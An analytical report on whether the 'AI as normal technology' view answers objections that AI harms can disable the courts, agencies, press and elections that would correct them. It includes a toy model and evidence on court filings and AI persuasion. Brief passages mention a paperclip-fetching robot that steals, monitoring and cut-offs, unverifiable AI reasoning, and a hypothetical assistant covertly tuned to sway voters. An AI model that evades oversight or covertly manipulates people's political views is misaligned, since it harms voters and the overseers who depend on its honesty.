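# Does the normal-technology view of AI have an answer to entrenchment objections?

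## The normal-technology view and the objection that some harms disable their own remedy

The normal-technology view holds that artificial intelligence is a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects on society will arrive over decades as people and organisations work out how to use it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor named the view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They expect a transformation on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but they think the laws, habits and organisations that shaped earlier machines can shape AI too.

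Narayanan and Kapoor wrote against the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human and perhaps beyond human control. The best-known version of that view is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*. The two groups later compared their positions in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo's group expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with progress speeding up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect economic growth, but at a gradual, year-on-year pace.

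The disagreement matters for policy. If change takes decades, a society can notice and correct many harms after they appear, so it has less reason to stop people from building powerful AI. The entrenchment objection is that some AI harms may damage a society's correcting institutions, meaning the courts, elections, regulators, press, unions and universities that notice harm and reverse it. A society that planned to fix harms afterwards would then have lost some of its means of fixing them.

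### Four steps, each with its own brake

Narayanan and Kapoor divide AI's path from research to widespread use into four stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as the large language models inside chatbots. Innovation is the development of products that use those methods. Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the broader social process through which use spreads, and for a disruptive technology it can require changes to the structure of firms, social norms and the law.

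Narayanan and Kapoor give invention the least weight in their argument. They mention some things that slow it: computing power costs money, and researchers herd around popular ideas, as they did during the decades when the field sidelined neural networks. But their case for slow impact is meant to hold even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, because the later steps hold the effects back. So neither a weak product release nor a breakthrough is evidence about whether the view is right. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2025) told the new supporters that they had probably misunderstood it.

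Innovation is slower where mistakes can do harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat every human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software lets the car drive in more places, which yields more data for improving the software. Their loop took more than two decades because they could not safely scale up each round the way a chess program can. Innovation is also slowed because much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so developers have to learn it sector by sector, and sometimes firm by firm.

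The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives two main examples of adoption and diffusion. The first is a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the hospital software maker Epic, that looked accurate in the company's own tests. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model was identifying sepsis from its treatment. Experiences like this make hospitals and their regulators cautious. The second example is the electrification of factories. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, productivity barely rose, because owners replaced steam engines with electric motors and changed nothing else. The gains came once they rebuilt factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

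Narayanan (2026) still held to this picture after another year of fast progress in AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to machine-learning researchers, he said the last stage, adaptation, takes decades. He thinks it has not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI agents early. He added that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

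### Risk at the point of use

On the normal-technology view, the benefits and risks of AI arise mostly when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it. Many steps separate a new capability from its effects on society, and people can intervene at each one. Phishing, for example, uses fake emails to steal passwords. A model cannot distinguish a scammer's request for a persuasive email from a shop's, so Narayanan and Kapoor think that training models to refuse is a weak defence. They have more confidence in mail filters, browser warnings and staff training, which work no matter who wrote the email.

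They treat the fear of runaway machines in the same way. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing without limit, but dispute that greater capability leads to power. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible and it steals them. Its owner would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. In their view, a system has to behave well in smaller decisions before it gets access to consequential ones, and auditing, monitoring and automatic cut-offs catch much of the remaining misbehaviour.

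In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor claim that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, external to the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The "should be" matters because some of these limits have to be maintained. A speed limit that comes from physics stays in place by itself, but one that comes from medical-device approval, malpractice law or a licensing board lasts only while the institutions behind it do their work. The view therefore relies on institutions both to slow harm down and to repair it afterwards.

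Correcting harms after they occur often works. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading. Cruise, a self-driving-car company that was more aggressive than its competitor Waymo, lost its licence, fell behind and headed for closure. In both cases the harm was visible, people could roughly identify its cause, and an authority still had the power to act afterwards.

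### Resilience in place of nonproliferation

Resilience is a society's capacity to take a shock, limit the damage and recover while keeping its core functions. Narayanan and Kapoor take the idea from Marchant and Stevens, who distinguished four ways of governing a new technology. Risk analysis and precaution act before harm occurs, while liability and resilience act after it. Marchant and Stevens thought the first two suited AI poorly because nobody can establish its risks before deployment, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree. Liability is a better fit, though causes are often uncertain and lawsuits can discourage development. Resilience is a hybrid in practice, because the response follows the harm but most of the work is preparation.

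The essay sorts resilience policies into four groups:

- Societal resilience in the broad sense: protecting the foundations of democracy, above all those that AI weakens, such as the free press and equitable labour markets.
- Prerequisites for good defences and good policy, including research on AI risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, more technical expertise in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
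- Measures that help whatever AI turns out to be. Early-warning systems belong here, as do defences against known risks, duties to report adverse events, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
- Measures that help if AI is normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. These include more competition, open release of models, wide access to AI for defenders, and several regulators in place of one.

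Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies and hope that people with very different fears about AI can agree on them. They recommend the fourth more cautiously and are ready to change course on it.

The main alternative that "AI as Normal Technology" rejects is nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it, export controls on chips, and bans on open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). The paper argues that enforcement would have to grow harsher every year, because the know-how has already spread, the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling, and malicious actors can ignore a licensing rule. It also appeals to the liberal principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

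The objection to nonproliferation that matters most for entrenchment is that it concentrates power. If a few companies hold the only strong models, one flaw reaches every application that relies on them, much as worms spread through near-identical Windows machines in the 2000s. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a firm so big that market discipline comes too late, because the firm "might take down civilization with it" before it goes out of business. They regard this concentration as a bigger problem than AI accidents, and say this is why their policy stresses resilience and decentralisation. Their case against nonproliferation therefore takes power into account, and it already argues that some harms are hard to reverse, in this case the harm of a few companies controlling AI.

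### What Narayanan and Kapoor already concede

The same Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists eleven large-scale risks that fall short of catastrophe. Four concern work and fairness: entrenched bias and discrimination, heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse labour conditions and rising inequality. The other seven are concentrated power, weaker social trust, a polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press, democratic backsliding, mass surveillance and help for authoritarian rule. Roughly speaking, those seven damage the institutions and conditions a society uses to correct itself.

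They write that if AI is normal technology, these risks become far more important than the catastrophic ones. The risks come from people and organisations using AI to advance their own interests, which amplifies instabilities that already exist. They cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent, with its harsh work, crowded cities and the political movements that grew out of them.

"AI as Normal Technology" compares its list of risks with a distinction by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who separates decisive existential risk, such as an overt AI takeover, from accumulative existential risk, in which smaller AI-induced damage builds up and erodes political and economic structures. The paper finds the comparison apt up to a point, but says that Kasirzadeh's version relies on threat actors such as cyberattackers, whereas its own concern is simply the current path of capitalism. It judges that its risks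 are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious". The entrenchment dispute depends on that sentence, yet the paper gives no separate argument for "unlikely", the most contested word in the passage. It does say at the outset that it aims to state a worldview and will not answer every counterargument.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a further, perhaps more telling, concession about social media. They think competition led companies to neglect safety, market forces did not fix the problem, and regulators acted slowly. They think much of the difference from cars and aircraft is that social media's harms are harder to trace to a cause. Investigators can usually identify the part that failed in a plane crash, while researchers still dispute how recommendation algorithms affect people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social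 media. They add that regulation lags behind technology even when diffusion is slow, which they call the pacing problem.

Two later texts bring the view closer to addressing the objection. The essay had presented resilience mainly as a way to handle potential catastrophes. In the September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they should have been clearer that resilience also has an important role against more diffuse risks. Resilience is therefore their answer to the slow decline of a press or a democracy as well as to a cyberattack, but critics think it fails against slow decline.

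The other text, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), appeared in November 2026, when the pair and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL), a non-profit research organisation. It sets out four theses. Advanced AI is a transformative general-purpose technology with broad potential benefits. The speed of human and organisational change limits the pace of transformation more than progress in capabilities does. Established institutions are an important source of stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. Society needs a broad portfolio of defences, in which alignment (getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend) is only one part and resilience, now the most neglected, becomes central.

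In the third thesis, proponents of the normal-technology view state outright that the institutions they rely on will stop doing their job unless somebody repairs them. The guide had already criticized "sclerotic institutions", citing air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. The criticism there was that slow institutions hold up the benefits of AI, but an institution too slow to adopt a useful tool may also be too slow to stop a harmful one.

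The guide concedes in a footnote that the whole normal-technology thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement arrives. STABL's founders now want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. However, the entrenchment objection applies even to ordinary AI used by ordinary firms and governments, so evidence about self-improvement barely affects it.

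### The objection in premises

Correction capacity is how quickly and reliably a society's correcting institutions can detect a harm and undo it. A self-entrenching harm, whatever its size, lowers the correction capacity needed to reverse it. The faulty sepsis tool may have led to deaths, but it did not weaken the hospital records and outside researchers that exposed it. The closure of the only newspaper that covers a county's courthouse is a much smaller harm, but it removes the reporter who would have written about later harms there.

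The entrenchment objection then runs as follows.

1. Resilience works only if correcting institutions work.
2. Some AI harms weaken correcting institutions.
3. Past some point the weakness feeds itself: weaker institutions let more harm through, which weakens them further.
4. Therefore resilience fails against these harms, which are the ones against which a society most needs it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the first premise. Their first group of resilience policies aims to protect democratic foundations, and STABL's third thesis describes institutions as a source of stability. They also accept the second premise, since they say that AI weakens the free press and list democratic backsliding and mass surveillance as risks. Critics differ over the mechanism. Some point to officials and readers who hand their judgement to software, others to rulers and firms that no longer need people's labour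 or consent.

The third premise is the only one they have not accepted, though they have not explicitly denied it. The phrase "unlikely to be existential" suggests they expect the damage to stop at some point, and the call for reform suggests they think someone will still be able to carry reforms out.

The conclusion also does not follow from the third premise, because a point of no return could exist without any society reaching it. Someone could accept all three premises and still think resilience is adequate, because AI will do too little damage to reach that point or because institutions will have grown sturdier by then. The critic must therefore claim that AI will plausibly push some important society past it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about this unstated claim, and people tend to repeat the same arguments about it when they do not use numbers.

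### A toy model of harm and correction

The equation below, devised for this report, illustrates the premises and shows which quantity each side is arguing about. It is not a forecast, and nobody has estimated its numbers from data.

dH/dt = s − k·H·(1 − c·H)

H is the amount of harm in a society, from 0 (none) to 1 (total), and the left-hand side is how fast H changes. On the right, s is the new harm that arrives each year, and the rest is the harm that institutions remove. Undamaged institutions remove harm at the rate k, the correction capacity, so k = 0.4 means a rate of 40% of existing harm a year. The bracket represents entrenchment, and c sets how strongly harm weakens the institutions. If c = 0, harm doesn't weaken them and the bracket equals 1. If c = 1, the removal rate falls in proportion to the harm and reaches zero when harm is total.

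Harm is steady when removal equals new harm. Take k = 0.4 and s = 0.05. If c = 0, harm settles at 0.125. If c = 1, it settles only slightly higher, at 0.146, but there is also a tipping point at 0.854. After a shock that raises harm to 0.8, harm falls back to 0.146. After a shock that raises it to 0.9, harm does not fall back, because institutions at that level remove only 0.036 a year while 0.05 arrives. To recover, the society would have to cut new harm below 0.036 a year, even though harm was stable at 0.05 a year before the shock.

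If s rises to 0.11 and c = 0, harm settles at 0.275, which is worse but stable. If c = 1, harm never settles, because the amount institutions remove first rises with harm and then falls. At H = 0.2 they remove 0.064 a year, because there is little harm to remove. At H = 0.5 they remove 0.1, their maximum. At H = 0.8 they remove only 0.064 again, because they have become too weak. For any c of at least one half, the maximum is k/(4c), and if more new harm than that arrives each year, total harm keeps growing.

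| New harm a year (s) | Correction capacity (k) | Disabling effect (c) | Harm settles at | Tipping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.125 | none |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.146 | 0.854 |
| 0.11 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.275 | none |
| 0.11 | 0.4 | 1 | never | already past it |
| 0.11 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.329 | none |
| 0.11 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.327 | 0.673 |
| 0.09 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.342 | 0.658 |

The fourth row illustrates the entrenchment objection. Harm takes about 36 years to rise from 0.146 to 0.854. For about 18 of those years, it is between 0.4 and 0.6 and grows by little more than 0.01 a year. Anyone who measured it during that period would see serious problems that seemed to be holding steady. The rise doesn't require a fast takeoff or a machine with its own goals, and it fits within the decades that the normal-technology view allows for diffusion.

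The model leaves out that a real society has many kinds of harm and many institutions, and the press may grow stronger while the courts weaken. New harm also does not arrive at a fixed rate. If licensing boards and courts help hold harm back, as the claim about external limits implies, then s should rise with H, and the model understates the danger. But c could also be negative, meaning that harm strengthens correction. The Flash Crash is an example, since the crash itself led to the new curbs. Nuclear power is arguably another, since Narayanan and Kapoor write that it provoked a powerful backlash in many countries because people felt the safety risks locally. If c is zero or negative, there is no tipping point, and resilience is the right policy.

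### Which quantity each reply is about

Defenders of the normal-technology view have four replies available, and in the model they act on different letters.

If AI takes decades to spread, less new harm arrives each year, which means a lower s. In the model, lowering s from 0.11 to 0.09 is enough to make a harm that never settles level off at 0.342. But if slow diffusion merely delays the rise of s to 0.11, it helps permanently only if institutions use the time to raise k or lower c, so the reply needs institutional adaptation too. It also matters whether the harms in question depend on full diffusion. Factories had to reorganise before they benefited from electricity, but it is much less clear that anyone has to reorganise before machine-written text pollutes the information that voters rely on.

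A resilience budget is money, staff and spare capacity set aside in advance to detect, absorb and undo harm. Proposing one assumes that it can raise k. If k rises from 0.4 to 0.5, the runaway case settles at about 0.33.

Pluralism of actors, the spread of power and AI capability among many governments, firms, courts and citizens, would mainly lower c. Damage to one correcting body would leave the others able to act, so a given amount of harm would disable less correction. Halving c from 1 to 0.5 brings harm to rest near 0.33, as the bigger budget does. But with the bigger budget, a sudden shock could still push harm past a tipping point at 0.673. Halving c removes the tipping point, because removal keeps rising with harm over the whole range. If the model is even roughly right, a society that fears sudden shocks should value pluralism above an equally effective increase in spending. Real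 measures will often combine the two. Public money for local reporting, for example, adds capacity and another body that can keep working when others fail.

The remaining reply is the historical record, which is evidence about c rather than a lever. If earlier technologies did great damage and societies recovered every time, that suggests harm seldom disables correction very much. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay offers several cases of industries that raced to the bottom on safety until regulation stopped them, including garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats and mining. These cases are good evidence that k can be high. They are weaker evidence about c, because a boiler explosion or a factory fire kills workers and passengers but leaves the legislature intact. Better evidence about c would come from cases in which the harm struck the legislature, the courts or the press.

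For the same reason, calm periods are poor evidence. At s = 0.05, harm settles at 0.125 in a society where it cannot damage institutions, and at 0.146 in one where it can disable them completely. A historian could not tell these societies apart from the record, yet at s = 0.11 the first is stable and the second collapses.

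## The case that everyday AI use weakens courts, agencies and the press

A period without visible crises cannot show whether harm from AI disables the means of correcting it, so critics of the normal-technology view have mostly looked for ways that ordinary AI use makes an institution worse at noticing and fixing its own mistakes. Several of the mechanisms they propose require only today's AI. These critics can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is an ordinary technology, that it spreads no faster than organisations change, and that people stay in charge of it. They argue that the damage comes from people using the tools as intended, for sensible reasons.

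In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), Boston University law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey make the case most bluntly, calling current AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". They define an institution as the shared norms and habits of a field such as law or medicine, which organisations like courts and hospitals put into practice. They think people keep institutions going, and revise their rules when circumstances change, by gaining expertise, taking responsibility for decisions, giving reasons and arguing with one another.

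Their argument relies on affordances, the uses that an object encourages, as a mug encourages lifting. They think AI encourages people to hand over skilled work, which erodes expertise. If the software works well, budget pressure leads managers to replace staff, who then never pass on their knowledge to successors. If it works badly, the remaining staff spend their time fixing its mistakes.

AI also makes managers more likely to automate decisions. The rules are then built into software, where the people subject to them cannot see or dispute them, and no official is left who might refuse to apply them. The example given of such a refusal is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of incoming American missiles as false and did not pass it on to his superiors.

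Finally, they think AI isolates people, who now consult a tool instead of a colleague. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI-written work that makes more work for whoever receives it. In the survey, 54% of recipients came to see the sender as less creative and 50% as less capable. That is evidence of irritation with careless colleagues, but only weak evidence that AI isolates people.

Hartzog and Silbey write that AI rarely produces original ideas, which is hard to maintain about the models of 2026. But their case is stronger without that claim, because institutions have more reason to delegate to a more competent system.

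### A sentence that nobody can appeal

Hartzog and Silbey ask readers to imagine a judge who gives a defendant convicted of fraud a much longer sentence than the prosecutor recommended or similar defendants recently received. The judge says her AI system avoids bias and strikes the right balance between deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and incapacitation, though nobody can know how it does so.

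The loss of expertise starts with individual judges. Sentencing depends on questions such as whether a defendant has taken responsibility, and judges presumably get better at answering them with practice. A judge who defers to AI on these questions loses that practice, and a newly appointed judge may never get it.

The damage to the decision is more serious. An appeal court checks a judge's reasons against the evidence and the law. If a judge who relied on software has no reasons to give, the defendant does not know what to contest and the appeal court has little to check. A mistake that a higher court would once have overturned now stands, and other judges who use the same software may repeat it. Courts correct themselves through appeals, so weakening appeals makes the harm self-entrenching.

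Isolation matters less in this example. Judges and clerks who consult software might argue less with each other about what a fair sentence is, and over many years those arguments shape practice. The effect would be hard to see in any single case.

A legislature could forbid criminal sentences given without reasons. Hartzog and Silbey expect people who need to save money or finish quickly to weaken such rules in practice. That is a forecast, and the sentencing case is a thought experiment, but they also cite real cases, including a Dutch system that falsely accused 30,000 parents on welfare of fraud and left them without recourse. They take this case from *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book by Narayanan and Kapoor, so the two sides agree about what happened. The case fits either view, because the parents had no remedy at the time but the errors did come to light.

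### Governance as a loop

In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft from March 2026, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues examine what happens when millions of people and officials use AI at once. They describe governance as a loop of input, processing and feedback. Citizens provide input through votes, complaints, lawsuits and comments on proposed rules. Officials process this input by weighing it and making a decision. They then give feedback by telling the public what they decided and why, clearly enough for people to contest the decision and act differently next time.

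Each stage can fail even if every AI system behaves well. Suppose an agency invites comments on a rule and verifies everyone's identity. Officials used to treat a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer cared enough to put in the effort. Once anyone can produce such a letter in a minute, officials misread what the public wants, even though no letter is fraudulent. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues identify seven threats of this kind. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of how each would affect correction.

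| Threat | What goes wrong | Effect on correction |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people think and write with a few similar models, so public debate narrows | Fewer people describe a problem in a way that would expose it |
| Belief reinforcement | Assistants that remember and please their users harden existing views | True corrections change fewer minds |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap, plausible submissions exceed what staff can read | Real complaints wait in the queue |
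| Epistemic flood | Producing political content costs far less than checking it | Corrections arrive too late |
| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how an AI-assisted decision came about | Appeals and audits have little to examine |
| Normative centralization | Governments buy models with the developers' values built in | Elected officials control less of what agencies do |
| Power concentration | Institutions depend less on citizens' work and cooperation | Officials have less reason to respond |

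Unauditable authority damages feedback most directly. Human officials can hide their reasons too, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that courts can cross-examine a person, who also has a reputation to lose, while nobody can yet confirm that the reasoning an AI model displays is the reasoning that produced its answer. They add that a caseworker handles hundreds of decisions and an AI system can handle millions, too many to review one by one. Trade secrets, privacy law or contracts may also prevent investigators from examining the system at all.

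The number of decisions is probably less of an obstacle than they suggest. An auditor who rechecks 1,000 decisions picked at random from a million can estimate a 3% error rate to within about one percentage point. This does not help the individual whose claim the system wrongly refused, but the public would learn that something was wrong. Sampling works only if the auditor can see the records, so secrecy looks like the bigger danger, and a law can address it.

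The flood of AI-generated content affects whether corrections reach people in time. In January 2024, an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters received calls imitating President Biden's voice and urging them to save their vote for November. The calls cost almost nothing to make, but tracing them took a forensic investigation across several states. In 2022, Ukraine's wartime government also had to respond to a fake video of President Zelenskyy calling for surrender. People exposed both fakes quickly, so these cases show that correction takes a lot of effort, not that it fails. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some agencies answered hoaxes within minutes with verified and often funny posts.

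Newspapers and broadcasters do much of this checking. Paul Horwitz, reviewing Hartzog and Silbey's article for Jotwell, a journal of short reviews of legal scholarship, summarises their worry that AI may make individual journalists more productive but undermines the shared practices and public trust that let a newsroom speak with authority. If so, the amount of cheaply produced content would surge just as the public became less willing to believe the people checking it.

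The congestion threat exists even without AI. After the 2020 American election, activists sent local election offices coordinated requests for public records, and Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. AI makes the tactic easier. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect swamped agencies to respond with harder forms or paid fast lanes, which would shut out citizens with the least time and money. This is the closest their account comes to a feedback loop like the one in the toy model, because the agency's defence against the requests also cuts it off from genuine complaints.

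### Good output, failing checks

An essay in Social Europe describes how an office could lose expertise for years before anyone notices. AI starts by helping staff. In a British government trial, for example, an assistant saved 20,000 civil servants about 26 minutes a day each. Managers then find that fewer people can produce the same output, and they cut junior posts first because AI most easily matches junior work. But junior staff are the ones who would have learned to do the senior work. The office still produces its briefings and rulings on time, so its performance measures don't show the loss.

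An invented example shows how misleading those measures could be. Suppose an agency decides 10,000 benefit claims a year with software that gets 3% of them wrong. Experienced staff catch 80% of the 300 errors, so 60 wrong decisions go out. Years later those staff have retired, and their successors, who have only ever worked with the software, catch 30%, so 210 wrong decisions go out. The agency still decides 10,000 claims at the same speed and cost, and its log of caught errors seems to have improved, falling from 240 a year to 90.

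If the software's error rate instead falls to 0.5% over those years, only 35 wrong decisions go out, fewer than at the start. So the outcome depends on whether the software improves faster than staff lose the ability to check it. But even with better software, staff would catch fewer errors if a change in the law or in the kind of claimant suddenly made it worse.

Social Europe presents an argument, not a study, and Rohde (2026), *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes itself as a conceptual synthesis. It calls the pattern "capability masking" followed by "capability erosion". Its best figure comes from a 2025 randomised trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Experienced open-source developers working on their own large code repositories took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had sped them up. AI coding tools have improved so much since then that the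 slowdown is a poor guide to 2026, but the misjudgement is still relevant. If skilled people cannot tell whether a tool is helping them, they may also not notice their skills fading, though the trial did not test whether this was happening.

Hartzog and Silbey cite a survey in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort when they used generative AI. Less self-reported effort doesn't establish a loss of skill. A direct test would measure how well the same staff work without the software before their office adopts it and again some years later, and compare them with staff in an office that never adopted it.

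Social Europe proposes something similar, a "dependency index" that tracks the gap between what people can do with the system and without it. But the gap also widens when the software improves, even if nobody has lost any skill, so people's score without the system is more useful.

*The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to explain why institutions might stop checking AI output. Checking takes effort from the person who does it, while the benefit, a reliable stock of shared knowledge, goes to everyone. Each person therefore does better by delegating and skipping the check, but if everyone does so they are all worse off, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Hila calls the result lock-in. The model is theoretical, and it produces this outcome only where people lack shared standards and institutions that enforce them. Professional rules that require checking would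 change the incentives, and Narayanan and Kapoor favour this sort of remedy. The entrenchment worry is that the bodies that write and enforce such rules also delegate their work to AI.

### What the court records show

The best data on strain come from the United States federal courts, where judges must deal with every case people file and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships. People without lawyers brought about 11% of non-prisoner civil cases until recently, but Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that their share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025. The rise is concentrated in cases that depend on a well-written account of events, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and is almost absent from patent and securities cases.

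Work per case also rose. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before generative AI. Each entry is a motion, response, order or hearing that somebody has to handle. Shah and Levy ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026. It flagged almost none from before ChatGPT, 1% from 2023 and 18% from early 2026.

Two other analyses support this. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) reports that self-represented cases grew 86% between the 2022 and 2025 fiscal years, while cases with lawyers grew 21%. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) found that the self-represented share of plaintiffs rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT and by about three points a year afterward.

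Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that AI caused the rise in filings. Filings began to climb in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. In 2025 federal agencies that used to sue on behalf of ordinary people pulled back, leaving individuals to bring their own cases. The response also questions the AI detector's accuracy, because the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for it did not cover legal text. In Shah and Levy's own sample, though, the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT.

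These objections have some force, but they do not explain the whole rise. The pandemic dip does not explain it, because by 2025 self-represented cases were 62% above their 2019 level while cases with lawyers were 3% below theirs. Debt would mainly produce more defendants without lawyers, but Cohen-Sasson counted plaintiffs. The retreat of federal enforcement came too late to explain the rise in 2023 and 2024. Small-claims filings in California did not rise. The complaint there is a one-page form that people can fill in without help, so this is what one would expect if AI had increased other filings by making drafting easier. Still, everyone got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no unaffected comparison group, and Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown causation.

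If Georgetown Law is right about enforcement, the case also shows one set of correcting institutions weakening and its work falling to another. The entrenchment objection expects damage to spread this way, though here politics rather than AI started the process.

It is also unclear whether the surge in complaints is harmful. More people are getting their complaints before a judge, which in the toy model could count as better detection of harm. But Cohen-Sasson found that courts dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI drafting, against 53.6% of comparable ones without, and that plaintiffs who filed them were no more likely to win. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's figures more hopefully, since self-represented people lost somewhat less often than before and settled a little more. The measured effect is a heavier load on courts, which may still decide cases well.

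### Persuasion

A court can take on more work before its decisions suffer, but an election depends directly on what people believe. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They also said that, by 2025, AI had not manipulated elections as many had forecast.

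*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a randomised trial, launched in August 2025, that compared AI models with a short video of a human advocate making the case for immigration. The models moved opinion by 0.203 scale points on average, about 50% more than the video's 0.135. However, a video of under a minute is a weak substitute for a trained canvasser.

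The tougher test is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the London School of Economics and elsewhere. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The AI's human competitors included professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. The AI was reliably more persuasive, even though these experts chose their own issues, researched them beforehand, practised for hours and could earn £1,000 bonuses.

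The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts matched an AI that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the researchers' conclusion that training humans does not appear to close the gap. This is consistent with the coaching result, because real campaigns would have no reason to slow their AI down.

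Earlier work found that conversations with AI shift people's attitudes by ten percentage points or more, but changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports experiments that found sizable effects on political behaviour as well.

Taken literally, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction might hold, because they were writing about persuading people to do things that harm themselves, such as sending their savings to a stranger. Agreeing with a chatbot about immigration does a person no such harm. But the entrenchment objection does not need the harder kind of persuasion. Most political opinions have very little effect on the person who holds them, so elections are exposed to persuasion that asks for no sacrifice, and AI is now better at this than the best humans that researchers could recruit.

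AI persuasion has little effect on an election until somebody uses it on enough voters. If a conversation moves ten in every hundred people who finish it, and 2% of voters finish one, the vote moves by 0.2 points, assuming the effect lasts until polling day. It may not, as there is some experimental evidence that AI's edge shrinks when people deal with it repeatedly. AI could therefore perform strongly in the laboratory without having swung any election. A company that adjusted an assistant millions of people already use would reach far more than 2% of voters, in private conversations that rivals and journalists cannot see. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that people have no common forum in which to spot or contest a bias that spreads this way. Experiments with recruited volunteers cannot show whether any company is doing this.

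### Compared with what?

Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?* includes the abstract of a reply to Hartzog and Silbey by Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School. Perlman asks what they are comparing AI with. They describe courts that give transparent reasons and newspapers that hold the powerful to account, but real institutions often do neither. For somebody who cannot afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed AI help is usually no help. The Boston Bar Association's *Expanding Access to Justice with Online Tools* describes software, some of it built at Perlman's law school, that guides people through court forms and lets legal aid groups serve more clients.

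Perlman is right that the baseline matters, and Hartzog and Silbey concede that institutions were already fragile. But prior weakness does not count against the entrenchment objection. In the toy model, a society that already has a lot of harm is closer to its tipping point, so a smaller push can take it past that point. Horwitz takes a similar view in the Jotwell review, calling AI an accelerant on a house already on fire. Prior weakness does undermine the word "destroys", because anyone measuring a decline in trust or independence will struggle to say how much of it AI caused.

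The evidence is therefore uneven. Solid data support AI's persuasive skill and the rise in court filings, though AI's share in the filings is still inferred. The evidence for loss of skill is mostly argument and self-report. The most important step, in which a weakened institution lets through harm that weakens it further, is supported only by argument. Hartzog and Silbey assert it, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe how it could happen. This evidence falls far short of justifying the phrase "death sentence". Present evidence does make plausible the narrower claim that AI is adding work and hiding errors in institutions with little spare capacity.

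AI could also add to that capacity. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, think AI agents could guide citizens through bureaucracy, detect attempts to manipulate them and help them organise against companies or governments. They say citizens would need open access to strong models, and people would still have to set the agenda, form a common will and make the final choice. Even then, they expect the best agents to fail unless somebody also repairs the institutions.

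## The case that AI lets rulers and firms depend less on people

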